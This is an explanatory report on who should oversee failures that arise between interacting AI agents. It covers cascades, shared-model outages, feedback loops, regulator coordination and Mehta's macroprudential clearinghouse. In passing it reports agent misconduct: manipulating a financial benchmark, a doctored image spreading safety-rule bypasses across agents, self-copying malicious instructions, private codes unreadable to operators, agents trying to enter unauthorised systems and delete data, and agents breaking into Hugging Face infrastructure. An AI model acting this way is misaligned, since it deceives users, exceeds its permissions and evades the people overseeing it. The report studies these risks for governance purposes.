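# Whose job is it to watch for failures that emerge between AI systems?

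## How failures arise between AI systems, and how oversight is divided

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out actions towards a goal someone has set. After each step, it checks the result and changes its approach if the step failed. Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents* uses this response to results to distinguish agents from chatbots, which answer a question and wait for the next one. In everyday cases from Australia described in *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), organisations use agents to book appointments, check stock and draft emails. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four British regulators coordinate, reports that in March 2026 most agents in practical use either proposed steps for a person to approve or handled a bounded job, such as an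 expense claim, once a person had authorised it. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) described agents as rapidly becoming more powerful and more common, in an ecosystem that generally lacks transparency and standard safety practices.

Most companies that deploy an agent rent or download the foundation model inside it, a general-purpose AI model that many products and agents run on. Only well-resourced developers can afford to train one at the frontier. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, therefore think it likely that a small number of similar models will power many agents, though they note that newer developers have begun to make strong models cheaply.

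A retailer's agent may order from a supplier's agent, which books a van through a courier's agent, and no single company controls all of them. This can lead to a failure between systems, which is harm that comes from how systems interact or what they share, even if no single system is faulty. Hammond and colleagues describe a system that works as intended locally while contributing to significant harm globally. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) cites some experimental support from Erisken and colleagues, whose tests found that adding up the results of each language model alone could not predict how a group of them behaved. It also cites Rushby's older point that safe components can make an unsafe whole in two ways. They can interact along a path nobody anticipated, or behave in an unanticipated way along a known path. The first is harder to oversee because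 nobody can be assigned to watch a path that no one knows about.

### Three mechanisms

A cascade is a failure that spreads because one system's output or outage disturbs the next. If system A produces a wrong output, system B can process it correctly and still pass a wrong result to system C, which does the same. Hammond and colleagues showed this pattern in a small experiment in which no system was malicious or broke down. They took 100 news articles, had one model write ten factual questions about each, and had another repeatedly rewrite the articles in different styles. At the start, the rewriting model could answer about 96% of the questions from the text. By the eighth rewrite, it could answer fewer than 60%. The average loss was roughly 6% per rewrite, which an editor checking any one step might let through. The models (GPT-4 and GPT-3.5) are old, and a current one would probably lose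 less each time, but small losses would still compound.

Cascades can also be fast. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues in which a single doctored image made one agent ignore its safety rules, then spread through routine exchanges across a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of compromised agents doubled every round, twenty rounds would cover a million.

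In a common-cause failure, many systems fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a design, even if they never interact. Hammond and colleagues raise the case of a foundation model update that inadvertently disconnects the agents running on the model. If a courier's agent and a hospital's scheduling agent both ran on it, they would stop at the same time, as would any backup agent on the same model. An investigator who tried to trace the fault from the courier to the hospital would find no path, because the two are linked only through a supplier that neither may think of as critical.

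A subtler failure, correlated behaviour, can occur while every agent keeps running. It means that agents act alike at the same time more often than independent agents would. *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised the case of traders who respond to new information using a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data. Correlated behaviour is more likely when many agents depend on one or a few foundation models, which researchers call model concentration or monoculture.

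The last mechanism is the feedback loop, in which systems react to each other's reactions, so that a small disturbance grows. Barr's other warning, that agents could speed up runs on bank deposits, is an example. An agent detects money leaving a bank and moves its owner's savings out. Other agents detect the larger outflow and do the same, so the run grows even though each agent serves its owner well.

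Whether a feedback loop grows or dies out depends on the size of each reaction relative to the one before. If each round is 1.1 times as large as the last, the disturbance is about 2.6 times its original size after ten rounds. At 0.9 times, it shrinks to about a third. When people are the ones reacting, ten rounds take long enough for them to reconsider. Software may go through the same rounds too quickly for anyone to do so, as trading algorithms did in the US flash crash of 2010.

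### The smart-grid scenario

The three mechanisms can reinforce one another. The most detailed account of how this might happen is a hypothetical scenario by Darius and colleagues at the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin. They imagine an electricity grid with AI agents at every level: in homes that both use and generate power, in "virtual power plants" that pool many homes and sell their capacity, in national control rooms, and on the lines between countries. Human operators run the control rooms today, and Darius and colleagues state explicitly that the agents are an assumption.

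The failure starts in the electricity market, where a favourable weather forecast produces a positive signal that passes a preset threshold in several trading bots. The bots buy, and the price rises a little. Other agents and human traders who follow price movements then buy too. Trade publications report the rise, which strengthens the sentiment the bots were reading, and the loop repeats. Prices drift away from the cost of generating power, then crash when something interrupts the loop, perhaps a power station outage or a wave of profit-taking.

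In a separate scenario, AI agents must together keep a power grid stable, though each sees only part of it. They learn to signal to one another in efficient codes that no human can read, so operators cannot tell normal traffic from abnormal. The coordination also works only under the conditions in which the agents learned it. When a malfunction or an attacker's false signals disrupt it, the agents stop cooperating and failures spread across the grid, causing a blackout that also shuts down hospitals, transport and communications.

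Several links in this scenario have evidence behind them. Chang and colleagues, cited in the paper, found herding in energy markets during oil-price swings and crises such as COVID-19, and agents in laboratory settings develop private signals. The chain as a whole has no such support, and the paper acknowledges that real trading agents may have sensible exit rules. It also describes contrarian agents that damp a bubble by selling into it. The scenario is best read as a worked example of how problems in markets, media and engineering could turn out to be the same problem.

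### A wider classification

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents into three types, based on the agents' goals and how their owners want them to behave. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, while conflict is the same failure among agents with different goals. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between sellers that should compete on price. Hammond and colleagues also identify seven underlying risk factors, which can lead to any of the three.

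| Risk factor | Meaning | An example they give |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | A trading agent trained for profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and so misled other traders |
| Network effects | A small change in agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole | Facts erode as models rewrite news articles |
| Selection pressures | Training, competition and users' choices favour harmful traits | Over generations of a cooperation game, GPT-4 agents cooperated less, while Claude agents held at 80–90% |
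| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and produce loops or chaos | Automated bidders fail to settle on their true values in an auction that should reward honest bids |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or use them to threaten | Ransomware pays better if the attacker can guarantee to restore the data |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | Different models each carry out one harmless-looking step of a cyberattack |
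| Multi-agent security | Interaction opens new routes for attack | Malicious instructions copy themselves from agent to agent |

Cascades and common-cause failures fall mostly under network effects, and feedback loops under destabilising dynamics. They fit the three failure modes less closely. When a shared model goes down, the agents that use it have not miscoordinated, fought or colluded, and Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that in some cases the agents' objectives are irrelevant. They also stress that the seven factors overlap and may be incomplete.

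In *New Report*, its February 2025 announcement of the report, the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. That assessment now looks dated, because Gradient Institute has since described agents in training and testing at leading AI laboratories that were each meant to work alone but found each other and began working together without explicit instruction.

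### Oversight follows the activity

In the smart-grid scenario, the problem spreads through a power market, the trade press, household appliances and a communications network. In most countries, different authorities oversee these, if anyone does. A sector regulator is a public authority whose powers cover one field of activity, such as finance, energy or communications. It gets its data mostly from the firms in that field, and its powers bind those firms. This arrangement lets regulators specialize in the field they supervise, but it also shapes what they focus on. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) treats the central question about AI systems for financial regulators as whether the systems' capabilities "could materially affect critical financial services".

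A single AI agent can carry out activities that fall to different regulators. The DRCF gives the example of a large British retailer whose AI assistant recommends products, takes orders, arranges delivery and issues refunds. The assistant reads customers' purchase histories, which concerns the Information Commissioner's Office. If it recommends store credit or insurance, the Financial Conduct Authority has an interest. If it searches other retailers' websites, the communications regulator Ofcom might have to treat it as a search engine. The Competition and Markets Authority would want to know about unfair refund terms, or about commercially sensitive information passing to rivals.

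An agent can also compare products, accept terms, pay and share personal data almost simultaneously, whereas a person would decide on each separately. Each regulator can claim responsibility for part of that sequence, but responsibility for a fault in how the parts fit together is harder to assign.

The DRCF, a forum of four regulators, warns that a network of AI agents can cause harm even if every agent in it looks benign. Among its members, the Information Commissioner's Office covers personal data across the whole economy, and the competition authority has a remit almost as broad. But each member looks for its own kind of harm, and the forum's paper covers only risks that its members have a mandate to address. The energy regulator, Ofgem, is not a member.

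Finance has gone furthest in distinguishing the soundness of individual firms from the soundness of the whole system. Microprudential supervision checks that each financial firm is sound by itself. Macroprudential supervision covers the whole financial system, but no other sector, and looks for risks that checks on individual firms would miss. For example, twenty funds might each hold a modest amount of the same bond and have a prudent rule to sell if its price falls by 5%. A supervisor who inspected them one at a time would find them all well run, and would have to add up their holdings to see that a 5% fall would bring twenty sellers to the market at once. *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar macroprudential concern from Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, who warned that AI trading agents could amplify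 volatility if they react in unison.

### Five jobs inside the word "watching"

People who argue about who should watch for failures between AI systems often have different jobs in mind. The work includes at least five jobs, which require different information and powers.

Before any failure occurs, somebody has to record which agents depend on which models, cloud services and data, and on one another. Hammond and colleagues point to "ecosystem graphs", a proposal by Bommasani and colleagues to document datasets, models and uses, and the technical and business ties between them.

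Detecting these failures requires measuring the network as well as its individual agents, for example by checking whether agents have started to act alike or whether a few have become central to the network. It also depends on incident reports, and Hammond and colleagues expect private companies to supply too few tools for reporting and monitoring if left to themselves.

Stopping a failure between AI systems requires acting quickly and having some control over the systems involved. The standard tool is a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a limit. Regulators could also require agents to return to an earlier strategy when their behaviour goes outside set limits.

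To find the cause of a failure afterwards, investigators need logs from several companies, kept in a form that can be combined, and they need to know which agent belonged to whom. The DRCF calls this the "many hands problem", because the model provider, system provider and deployer each hold part of the responsibility. The law may not help much, because Hammond and colleagues observe that if neither the developer nor the user of an agent could reasonably have expected the harm, possibly neither is liable.

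Changing the links is the slowest and most intrusive job. It could mean requiring important services to use different models, staggering model updates so that a bad one does not affect everyone at once, or capping the number of agents that may interact.

An organisation can be good at one part of oversight and bad at another. A cloud provider might detect and block a surge of strange traffic within seconds but have no authority to make a bank change its model. A financial regulator could order that change but might not learn of the surge until the news reported it.

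### Four answers and where they part

There are four competing positions on who should watch for failures between AI systems. The first is that sector regulators should keep the job and coordinate better, because they already have the expertise and legal powers. The second would give a single body the mandate to watch the whole, because no one is fully responsible for a risk that is split across everyone's remits. The third looks to the operators of shared infrastructure, such as the models, clouds, protocols, registries and marketplaces that agents from many organisations use. Gradient Institute, which sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share, stresses that some controls are beyond the reach of any deploying organisation. The fourth is that watching is not enough, because these failures are too quick or too unpredictable, and that the effort should go into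 changing the links between systems beforehand.

They part on five points of fact:

1. Can the overseer of one sector see a failure that starts in another?
2. Do AI agents fail together often enough for shared models to be a danger in practice?
3. Can any watcher act in time once a failure has begun?
4. Does a body with a system-wide mandate use it, or does it see the risk and hold back?
5. Who holds the facts that a watcher would need, and can they be pooled?

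## The case for sector regulators who coordinate

Most of the work AI agents do for businesses is already regulated. If an agent sells insurance, the firm behind it needs the same permission, and owes customers the same care, as if a salesperson had made the sale. Some people therefore want sector regulators to keep the job of watching for failures between AI systems. These regulators know what normal activity looks like in their field, they can demand records and impose penalties, and firms already answer to them. When a failure crosses sectors, supporters want regulators to share what they see with one another.

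British governments of both main parties have taken this approach. The 2023 white paper on AI regulation and the 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan both favoured broad principles that each regulator applies in its own sector.

### How the British forum works

The DRCF exists to keep its four members' rules consistent. It has no legal powers, so any order to a company comes from a member. A joint horizon-scanning team looks for technologies that will concern several members. For the March 2026 paper on agents, the team drew on a public call for views, wrote scenarios of how the technology might develop and ran workshops with specialists from all four regulators. The paper is meant for discussion and does not commit any of the regulators to a policy.

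The four regulators did agree on one principle, that existing law applies to agents and a company stays responsible for compliance however independently its agent acts. The DRCF also suggests mapping systems of several agents so that investigators can work out who was responsible for an error that passed through them. It wants clear thresholds above which an agent must ask a person for approval.

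Regulators have begun to use agents themselves. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has deployed some to look for harms such as drip pricing, in which a seller reveals compulsory fees only late in a purchase. The DRCF also envisages agents that alert human supervisors when a company departs from its declared controls. Such tools weaken the objection that regulators have too few staff to keep up, because a regulator that knows what harm looks like in its field can set software to search for it. They help less with failures between systems, which often take forms that nobody has described in advance.

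### One purchase, four regulators

The retailer's shopping assistant in the DRCF's example can place orders, apply discounts and issue vouchers within set spending limits. It exchanges data with payment processors, credit reference agencies, insurers and couriers, and it connects to other agents that adjust prices and coordinate supplies.

Suppose a customer asks a retailer's AI assistant for a washing machine. It compares models, checks a few other retailers' websites, recommends a model, offers store credit and books a delivery. Suppose also, though this fault is not in the DRCF's example, that the manufacturer's agent starts to list machines due from the factory next month alongside those in the warehouse, and the retailer's supply agent counts both as stock. Each agent follows its own convention correctly, but the assistant sells 3,000 machines that do not exist yet, many of them on credit,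 books vans to deliver them and then has to refund every customer.

| Regulator | What concerns it in an ordinary sale | What it would probably notice of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Whether a person has meaningful involvement in automated credit decisions, and whether the retailer keeps traceable logs | Little, since a stock count is not personal data |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Whether the firm offering credit avoids foreseeable harm to customers | A burst of credit agreements that customers sign and then cancel, if the lender reports it |
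| Ofcom | Whether the assistant's web searches expose customers to fraud or other illegal content, if the law treats it as a search service | Nothing |
| CMA | Refund terms, steering away from rivals' offers, and exchanges of sensitive information with competitors | Complaints about missing deliveries and slow refunds |

The FCA and the CMA would each hold part of the evidence. If their staff shared it, they could see that the cancelled loans and the missing deliveries came from the same retailer, and either regulator could then ask the retailer for its logs. Coordination is most useful in cases like this, because a regulator acting alone might well treat its half as a minor matter. But the staff would be comparing evidence after customers had lost money. The cause lies in a data feed between two businesses, and none of the four has much reason to look there until somebody complains.

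### What the Financial Stability Board asks of firms

In finance, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) also coordinates the work of national authorities and international standard-setters, though its decisions do not bind them. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report published in June, sets out twelve practices that banks, insurers and other financial institutions can choose to adopt.

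The first four practices cover how a firm governs AI as a whole: its strategy, who is accountable, how it manages and documents risk, and how it adapts. Practices 5 to 10 apply to particular uses of AI and cover risk assessment, choice of model, data, explainability, performance and human oversight. These ten practices concern a single firm, but practice 11, on cyber security, includes sharing information with others, and under practice 12, firms should manage the risks of outside suppliers, including concentration in the supply chain.

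Even these two are instructions to a single firm. A bank that follows practice 12 will find out that it depends on one model provider, but not that forty other banks depend on the same one, because somebody would have to collect all the banks' answers and add them up. Macroprudential bodies have that task within finance, but no one has it across sectors. The FSB reasons that responsible adoption by each institution reduces the risk to the financial system. That is true of many risks, but not when twenty prudent funds all plan to sell the same bond at the same price.

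The FSB also advises proportionality: large and highly connected firms should do more, while small firms may apply only the practices relevant to them. This is sensible for faults that stay inside a firm, but it could be misleading for common-cause failures, because several hundred small lenders with light controls and the same model might together matter as much as one large bank.

The final version appeared on 15 October 2026, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). It keeps the twelve practices, which remain voluntary, and adds material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. In one case study, a large life insurer found in testing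 that its agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files. This is decent evidence that practices aimed at one firm can catch faults within that firm.

Voluntary guidance may still matter. The law firm Skadden, in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expected the June draft to influence how supervisors behave. Another law firm, Orrick (2026), noted the FSB's own statement that it did not develop the practices to address the risks of frontier models, though some of them would help. Frontier models are the ones many firms are likely to share.

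### Clear accountability

Under the present system a firm cannot pass the blame to its software. British financial regulation goes further and makes named senior managers responsible for what happens in their part of the business. Supporters of sector regulation worry that a watcher for the whole system would make responsibility less clear. A bank whose agent caused harm could argue that the central body had seen the same data and raised no alarm.

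*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the accountability is as clear as it looks. Regulators hold a firm responsible on the assumption that its staff can foresee and control the risks of what they do. But an agent chooses how to carry out a task, so its actions may surprise the people who are supposed to answer for them.

Knowledge of the risks is also scattered along the supply chain. The developer of a model knows its limitations but not how customers will use it. The company that adapts the model is often smaller and less technically able than the developer. The firm that finally uses it understands its own business best, but may never hear of weaknesses that others found earlier in the chain. Reed and colleagues conclude that no one in the chain fully understands how the whole system works.

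They give three reasons why the regulated firm may be unaware of a risk. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from how several suppliers' technologies interact, and so appear only once the firm starts using the finished product.

Defenders of sector regulators have a good answer to the first of these objections. If the law makes the bank liable, the bank has a strong reason to insist that its suppliers disclose what they know, and it can refuse to use a product whose maker will not. Reed and colleagues would keep primary responsibility with the regulated firm, but have regulators extend their oversight to developers and other suppliers according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. (Microsoft, which is one such supplier, funded the research.) Supporters of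 sector regulation could adopt this reform without giving up their position.

The answer is much weaker when applied to the third reason. A contract can oblige a supplier to hand over information it has, but when a risk comes from an interaction nobody has examined, there is no information to hand over. The bank would still be liable, which might make it more cautious in general, but it would not know where to look. In the washing machine example, the retailer would pay for the refunds and the regulators would know whom to hold responsible, but nobody would have been able to foresee the fault.

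### Rules that do not depend on the technology

The FCA has no requirements specific to AI. Its Consumer Duty obliges financial firms to deliver good outcomes for customers, and it applies equally whether a person or an AI agent recommends the product. Supporters like such rules because AI changes faster than legislation. A law written for the chatbots of 2023 would barely have covered software that makes payments.

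The Bank of England long held that its existing frameworks were sufficient for AI. Breeden (2026) reopened the question in *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech to a conference of central bankers. She said authorities must keep asking whether frameworks that take no account of the technology remain sufficient, since they were not designed for autonomous agents. She thought it unrealistic to expect a person to check everything an agent does, and said that more sophisticated governance and accountability might be needed. On trading, she wanted regulators to ask both whether each firm uses AI models properly and whether the financial system can observe and contain the models' behaviour.

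Breeden, a deputy governor, treated as open a question that the Bank had regarded as more or less settled, though she did not say that the frameworks had failed and proposed no new law. She also addressed the system as a whole, which is what rules for individual firms handle worst.

The FSB advised institutions in a draft to think of AI as "virtual employees" but removed that advice from the final version, according to 金融界's *全球金融监管标准制定机构呼吁：银行、企业要加强对AI智能体的人工监管* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. The comparison was convenient because regulators have long held firms responsible for their staff. Reed and colleagues argue that it is flawed because an agent may mistake correlation for causation where a person would not, and its tolerance for risk may differ from its owner's in ways that are hard to detect or correct. A manager with a good record of supervising people could therefore supervise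 agents badly.

Supporters can fairly reply that this shows the existing authorities are learning. The FSB revised its advice within about four months. Breeden's own proposals also rely on existing institutions. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of agents make them herd. General rules can stay in place while specialists add detail to them.

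The new approval triggers are a useful test of how far the added detail can go. A firm would normally set one according to the size or risk of a single action. In the bank run that Barr described, each agent moves one household's savings. A transfer of £5,000 would probably not need approval, but 200,000 of them would take £1 billion out of a bank. A trigger that responded to the total would need data from many firms at once.

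### Duplicated powers

A central body with power to give orders could contradict a sector regulator. During an outage, the central body might want a bank to shut down a suspect agent immediately, while the FCA wanted payments to continue, and the bank would have to decide whom to obey. Firms would also face a second set of questions about the same systems, from officials who knew less about their business.

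However, regulators' responsibilities already overlap, as with the retailer the DRCF describes, which answers to four regulators for one assistant. The new body could issue conflicting orders only if it had the power to give orders, and it would not need that power to collect information and raise alarms.

Both sides can cite cyber security as a precedent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issues guidance, and the ICO, the FCA and Ofcom draw on it when they set requirements for firms. Enforcement has stayed with the regulators, as supporters of the sector model would wish. But those regulators rely on a central organisation to understand a threat they all share, and there is no obvious equivalent organisation for interactions between AI agents.

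The same field shows how quickly authorities can cooperate when they agree on the problem. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury jointly set out practical steps for financial institutions to prepare for cyber attacks that use frontier AI. Breeden acknowledged that much remained to be done, because firms must quickly patch newly discovered flaws across finance, its technology suppliers and national infrastructure such as energy and telecoms. One office can describe a software flaw to another, but officials who have each seen only part of a feedback loop may not realise that they have anything to share.

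### Regulators outside the forum

No regulator of energy, health or transport belongs to the DRCF. If the smart-grid scenario happened in Britain, Ofcom would be the only DRCF member that regulates any of the failed services. Coverage would be little better if a model update stopped a courier's and a hospital's agents at the same time. The CMA might hear from the courier's customers, and the ICO would hear from the hospital only if the failure affected personal data.

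Supporters reply that the ICO and the CMA already reach most of the economy, and that the CMA can designate large technology firms as having "strategic market status" and impose remedies on them. Those firms might include companies that supply models to every sector. The CMA must act on harms to competition and consumers, such as high prices or poor choice, so it could reduce dependence on one supplier as a side effect but could not act simply because many agents might fail together. The most natural reply is that the forum can admit more members, as it did in 2021 when the FCA joined, a year after the other three founded it.

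Adding one regulator each for energy, health and transport to the current four would close the most obvious gaps, and it would be cheap compared with creating a new authority. It would also make coordination harder, because the number of pairs that might need to share information would rise from six to 21. Each regulator can share only what firms must report to it or what it discovers itself. The members could avoid most of the separate conversations by sending their reports to a common register, but somebody would have to run it and work out whether separate entries about a cancelled loan and an empty delivery van described the same event.

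## The case for one body that watches the whole

Whoever ran a common register would need the authority to chase up entries from every sector. Supporters of a single oversight body would give it that authority and an explicit duty to look for risks that build up across institutions. They argue that few people will keep up this slow work unless it is their job. A regulator that misses a problem in its own field can expect an inquiry, but no official is responsible for counting how many banks, couriers and hospitals depend on one model.

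British ministers have accepted part of this argument. In their February 2024 consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, they wrote that regulators could not deal with AI's systemic effects "by acting in isolation", though they kept the sector-by-sector approach. Governments had reached a similar view of finance after the 2008 crisis, when they set up bodies such as the US Financial Stability Oversight Council and Britain's Financial Policy Committee. But extending those bodies' remit to AI agents would not be enough. Reed and colleagues point out that macroprudential tools address human failures and were not designed for failures that emerge as agents interact.

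### Mehta's early-warning system

The most detailed design is in Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. It adapts Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis, which require banks with riskier assets to hold more capital to absorb losses. Mehta sees two gaps in the oversight of AI labs. Someone may discover a danger but nobody may act on it, and reviews of one model at a time cannot reveal a risk that is growing in several labs at once.

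The system starts with "finders": the labs' own evaluation teams, contractors who try to break the models, independent researchers and government testers. They report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches, and faults in a model's goals or training, such as hidden backdoors.

The reports go to a government clearinghouse. In Mehta's American version, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, would receive them, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate them. Staff would rank each report by how far the damage could spread, whether anyone had confirmed a breach, and whether other labs had seen something similar, and then send it to one of four working groups. The groups would cover cyber attacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group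 would agree on its responses in advance, from disconnecting a system to alerting the National Security Council. Lab employees could serve on a group but would step aside when a report concerned their own employer.

The clearinghouse would also track what the labs share, such as base models, training data, cloud providers, testing suites, outside tools and staff who move between them. It would raise an alarm if, for example, the same jailbreak (a trick that makes a model ignore its safety rules) worked on two labs' models within one reporting period. Neither lab could see that pattern alone. Mehta acknowledges that the measurements this requires do not yet exist, and that banks had to report to regulators for decades before anyone could measure the links between them.

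### Three measures and a worked example

Mehta would use three measures to decide how strictly a lab must control a model. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A is the model's autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act alone to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, the share of downstream systems and users it could affect, also scaled from 0 to 1, relative to the most widely deployed model.

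Mehta's example is Model X, a hypothetical research agent that a lab uses internally. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot release code by itself, so A is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it writes to a software pipeline that feeds other systems, so R is 0.15. Its ECAR is therefore 3.15 × 10²⁵.

However, the lab has revealed only part of what the agent can access, so the clearinghouse gives A a range of 0.55 to 0.85 and R a range of 0.10 to 0.25, and uses the upper end of each range in its multiplication. The result is 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. Model X might well have fallen below that tier with fuller disclosure, so the rule gives labs a reason to disclose more.

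The second measure, Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH), is the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each hour counts for less if the experts depend on the lab or have limited access to the model.

| Who tested Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
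| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. The institute could make up the shortfall in 412 hours if it had full access to the model, but would need 1,030 hours with its current access. The lab could instead add about 1,370 hours from its own team, which would bring in no outside scrutiny. Mehta would discount hours spent repeating old tests, which would only partly close this loophole.

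The third measure, the Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), rates how consistently a model behaves safely under attack or in unfamiliar conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Model X scores 0.62 against a required 0.75 because it behaves less safely during long tasks. The lab would have to isolate it from most of the network, stop it writing to the pipeline until an independent audit, give it no new users or tools, and pay for outside evaluation. All the thresholds are illustrative.

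Two other parts of the design cover more than a single model. The clearinghouse could designate a lab as a Systemically Important AI Institution if its failure would have serious consequences for the wider AI ecosystem. The lab would then face stricter requirements in proportion to its overall size. A Capability Surge Index would track how fast the combined ECAR of the designated labs was rising, to help the clearinghouse decide when to tighten the rules for everyone.

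A and R are relative to the industry's leading systems, so if every lab's agents became more autonomous at the same pace, neither would change and combined ECAR would reflect only the growth in computing power. Mehta adds two other inputs, dangerous-capability tests and benchmark trends, which would probably detect some of what ECAR missed.

### Extending it beyond the labs

Mehta limits the system to AI that labs use internally, where the most capable models usually appear first and the law applies least. Such AI can still harm outsiders. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which agents under internal evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure. But most failures between systems would involve agents that ordinary businesses run, and Mehta leaves released products to a later phase.

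ECAR would be a poor guide to that phase. Suppose a modest model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, has an autonomy of 0.3 and is in use almost everywhere, with a reach of 0.9. Its ECAR is 8.1 × 10²³, about a thirty-ninth of Model X's. Yet an outage could stop couriers and hospital schedules on the same morning, while the loss of Model X would mainly inconvenience 400 researchers. Training compute may indicate how much harm a misaligned model could do, but it is a weak measure of how many organisations would stop working without that model. A count of dependent services, weighted by how essential they are, would be more useful for common-cause failures.

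The reports would also have to come from the organisations that use the agents. A lab knows how its model behaves in tests, but the hospital knows that its scheduling agent stopped and that staff had no backup. Thousands of these organisations would have to report serious incidents and list the models and services their agents depend on. The alarm would have to go off when agents in different sectors failed or abruptly changed their behaviour within the same hour. The working groups would need people who understand power grids, payments and hospitals.

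Enforcement would be harder too. The clearinghouse could restrict a lab's agent directly, but only someone with authority over hospitals could require a hospital to keep a second model as a backup.

One idea Mehta borrows from banking would transfer easily. Large banks must write "living wills", plans for closing down without causing other institutions to fail, and Mehta wants labs to prepare similar plans for shutting down a dangerous model. To write one properly, a lab would have to find out who relied on the model, which is information a system-wide watcher needs anyway.

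### What became of the other proposals

In autumn 2023 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set up a Central AI Risk Function, the nearest thing so far to a single watcher. It was to monitor AI risks across the whole economy and keep a register that regulators and outsiders could use as "a single source of truth". The register was also meant to help identify risks that fell between regulators' remits. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, endorsed the plan for such a unit but also called for a voluntary pilot in which leading labs would share their capability tests and computing use, to give the government the information it needed.

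The public has seen little of the register. A minister promised publication from spring 2024, according to an answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. That December, the minister Lord Vallance said only that the government was considering how best to engage the public (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The register still existed in February 2026, when another minister said it covered the full spectrum of AI risks, including loss of control (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Later that year, the government split the department's responsibilities among three other departments, according to its page on the *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. It is not publicly clear which of them now keeps the register.

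Even a well-kept risk register only lists what might go wrong, such as many services losing access to the same model. Somebody still has to find out which services currently use which model.

The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, gets better data of a different kind because developers give it access to models before release. But when an MP asked in March 2026 how the institute systematically learned of incidents in critical national infrastructure, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, described only its work with AI developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A developer might never hear that a water company's agent and an electricity supplier's agent had interfered with each other.

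In July 2026 the government set up an AI Taskforce that reports to the Prime Minister. It also moved responsibility for the institute to the same central office. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) describes the Taskforce's remit as improving public services and promoting growth, so it is not an obvious place for a body that may need to slow adoption.

The most promising development came in October, when Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The government was also considering how a cyber security bill could help identify near misses and reduce "AI-driven risk across organisations". In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could unfold faster and spread more widely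 than the incidents governments are designed to handle. If the bill required hospitals and utilities to report near misses, a central unit could learn about failures that no lab would see. For now this is an intention, and most of the planning concerns what to do after harm has occurred.

International proposals have produced less. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) called for a Geotechnology Stability Board, an expert body that would assess systemic weaknesses and coordinate responses among governments, much as the FSB does for finance. The idea came from *The AI power paradox* (Suleyman, 2023), an article written with Ian Bremmer, Eurasia Group's founder. The board was meant to protect geopolitical stability, and the main concern was hostile groups using AI as a weapon. Nobody appears to have set it up. In May 2026 OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States with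 China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), but that was also just a proposal.

In August 2026, the Financial Stability Board (2026) published a letter in which its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers about frontier models, especially their effect on cyber risk. He asked authorities to support safe releases and asked financial firms to make sure their critical suppliers were resilient. The board is concerned with those suppliers only as they affect finance, though the same suppliers may also serve hospitals and power companies.

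### Mandate, data and power

| Body or proposal | Mandate | Data | Power to compel |
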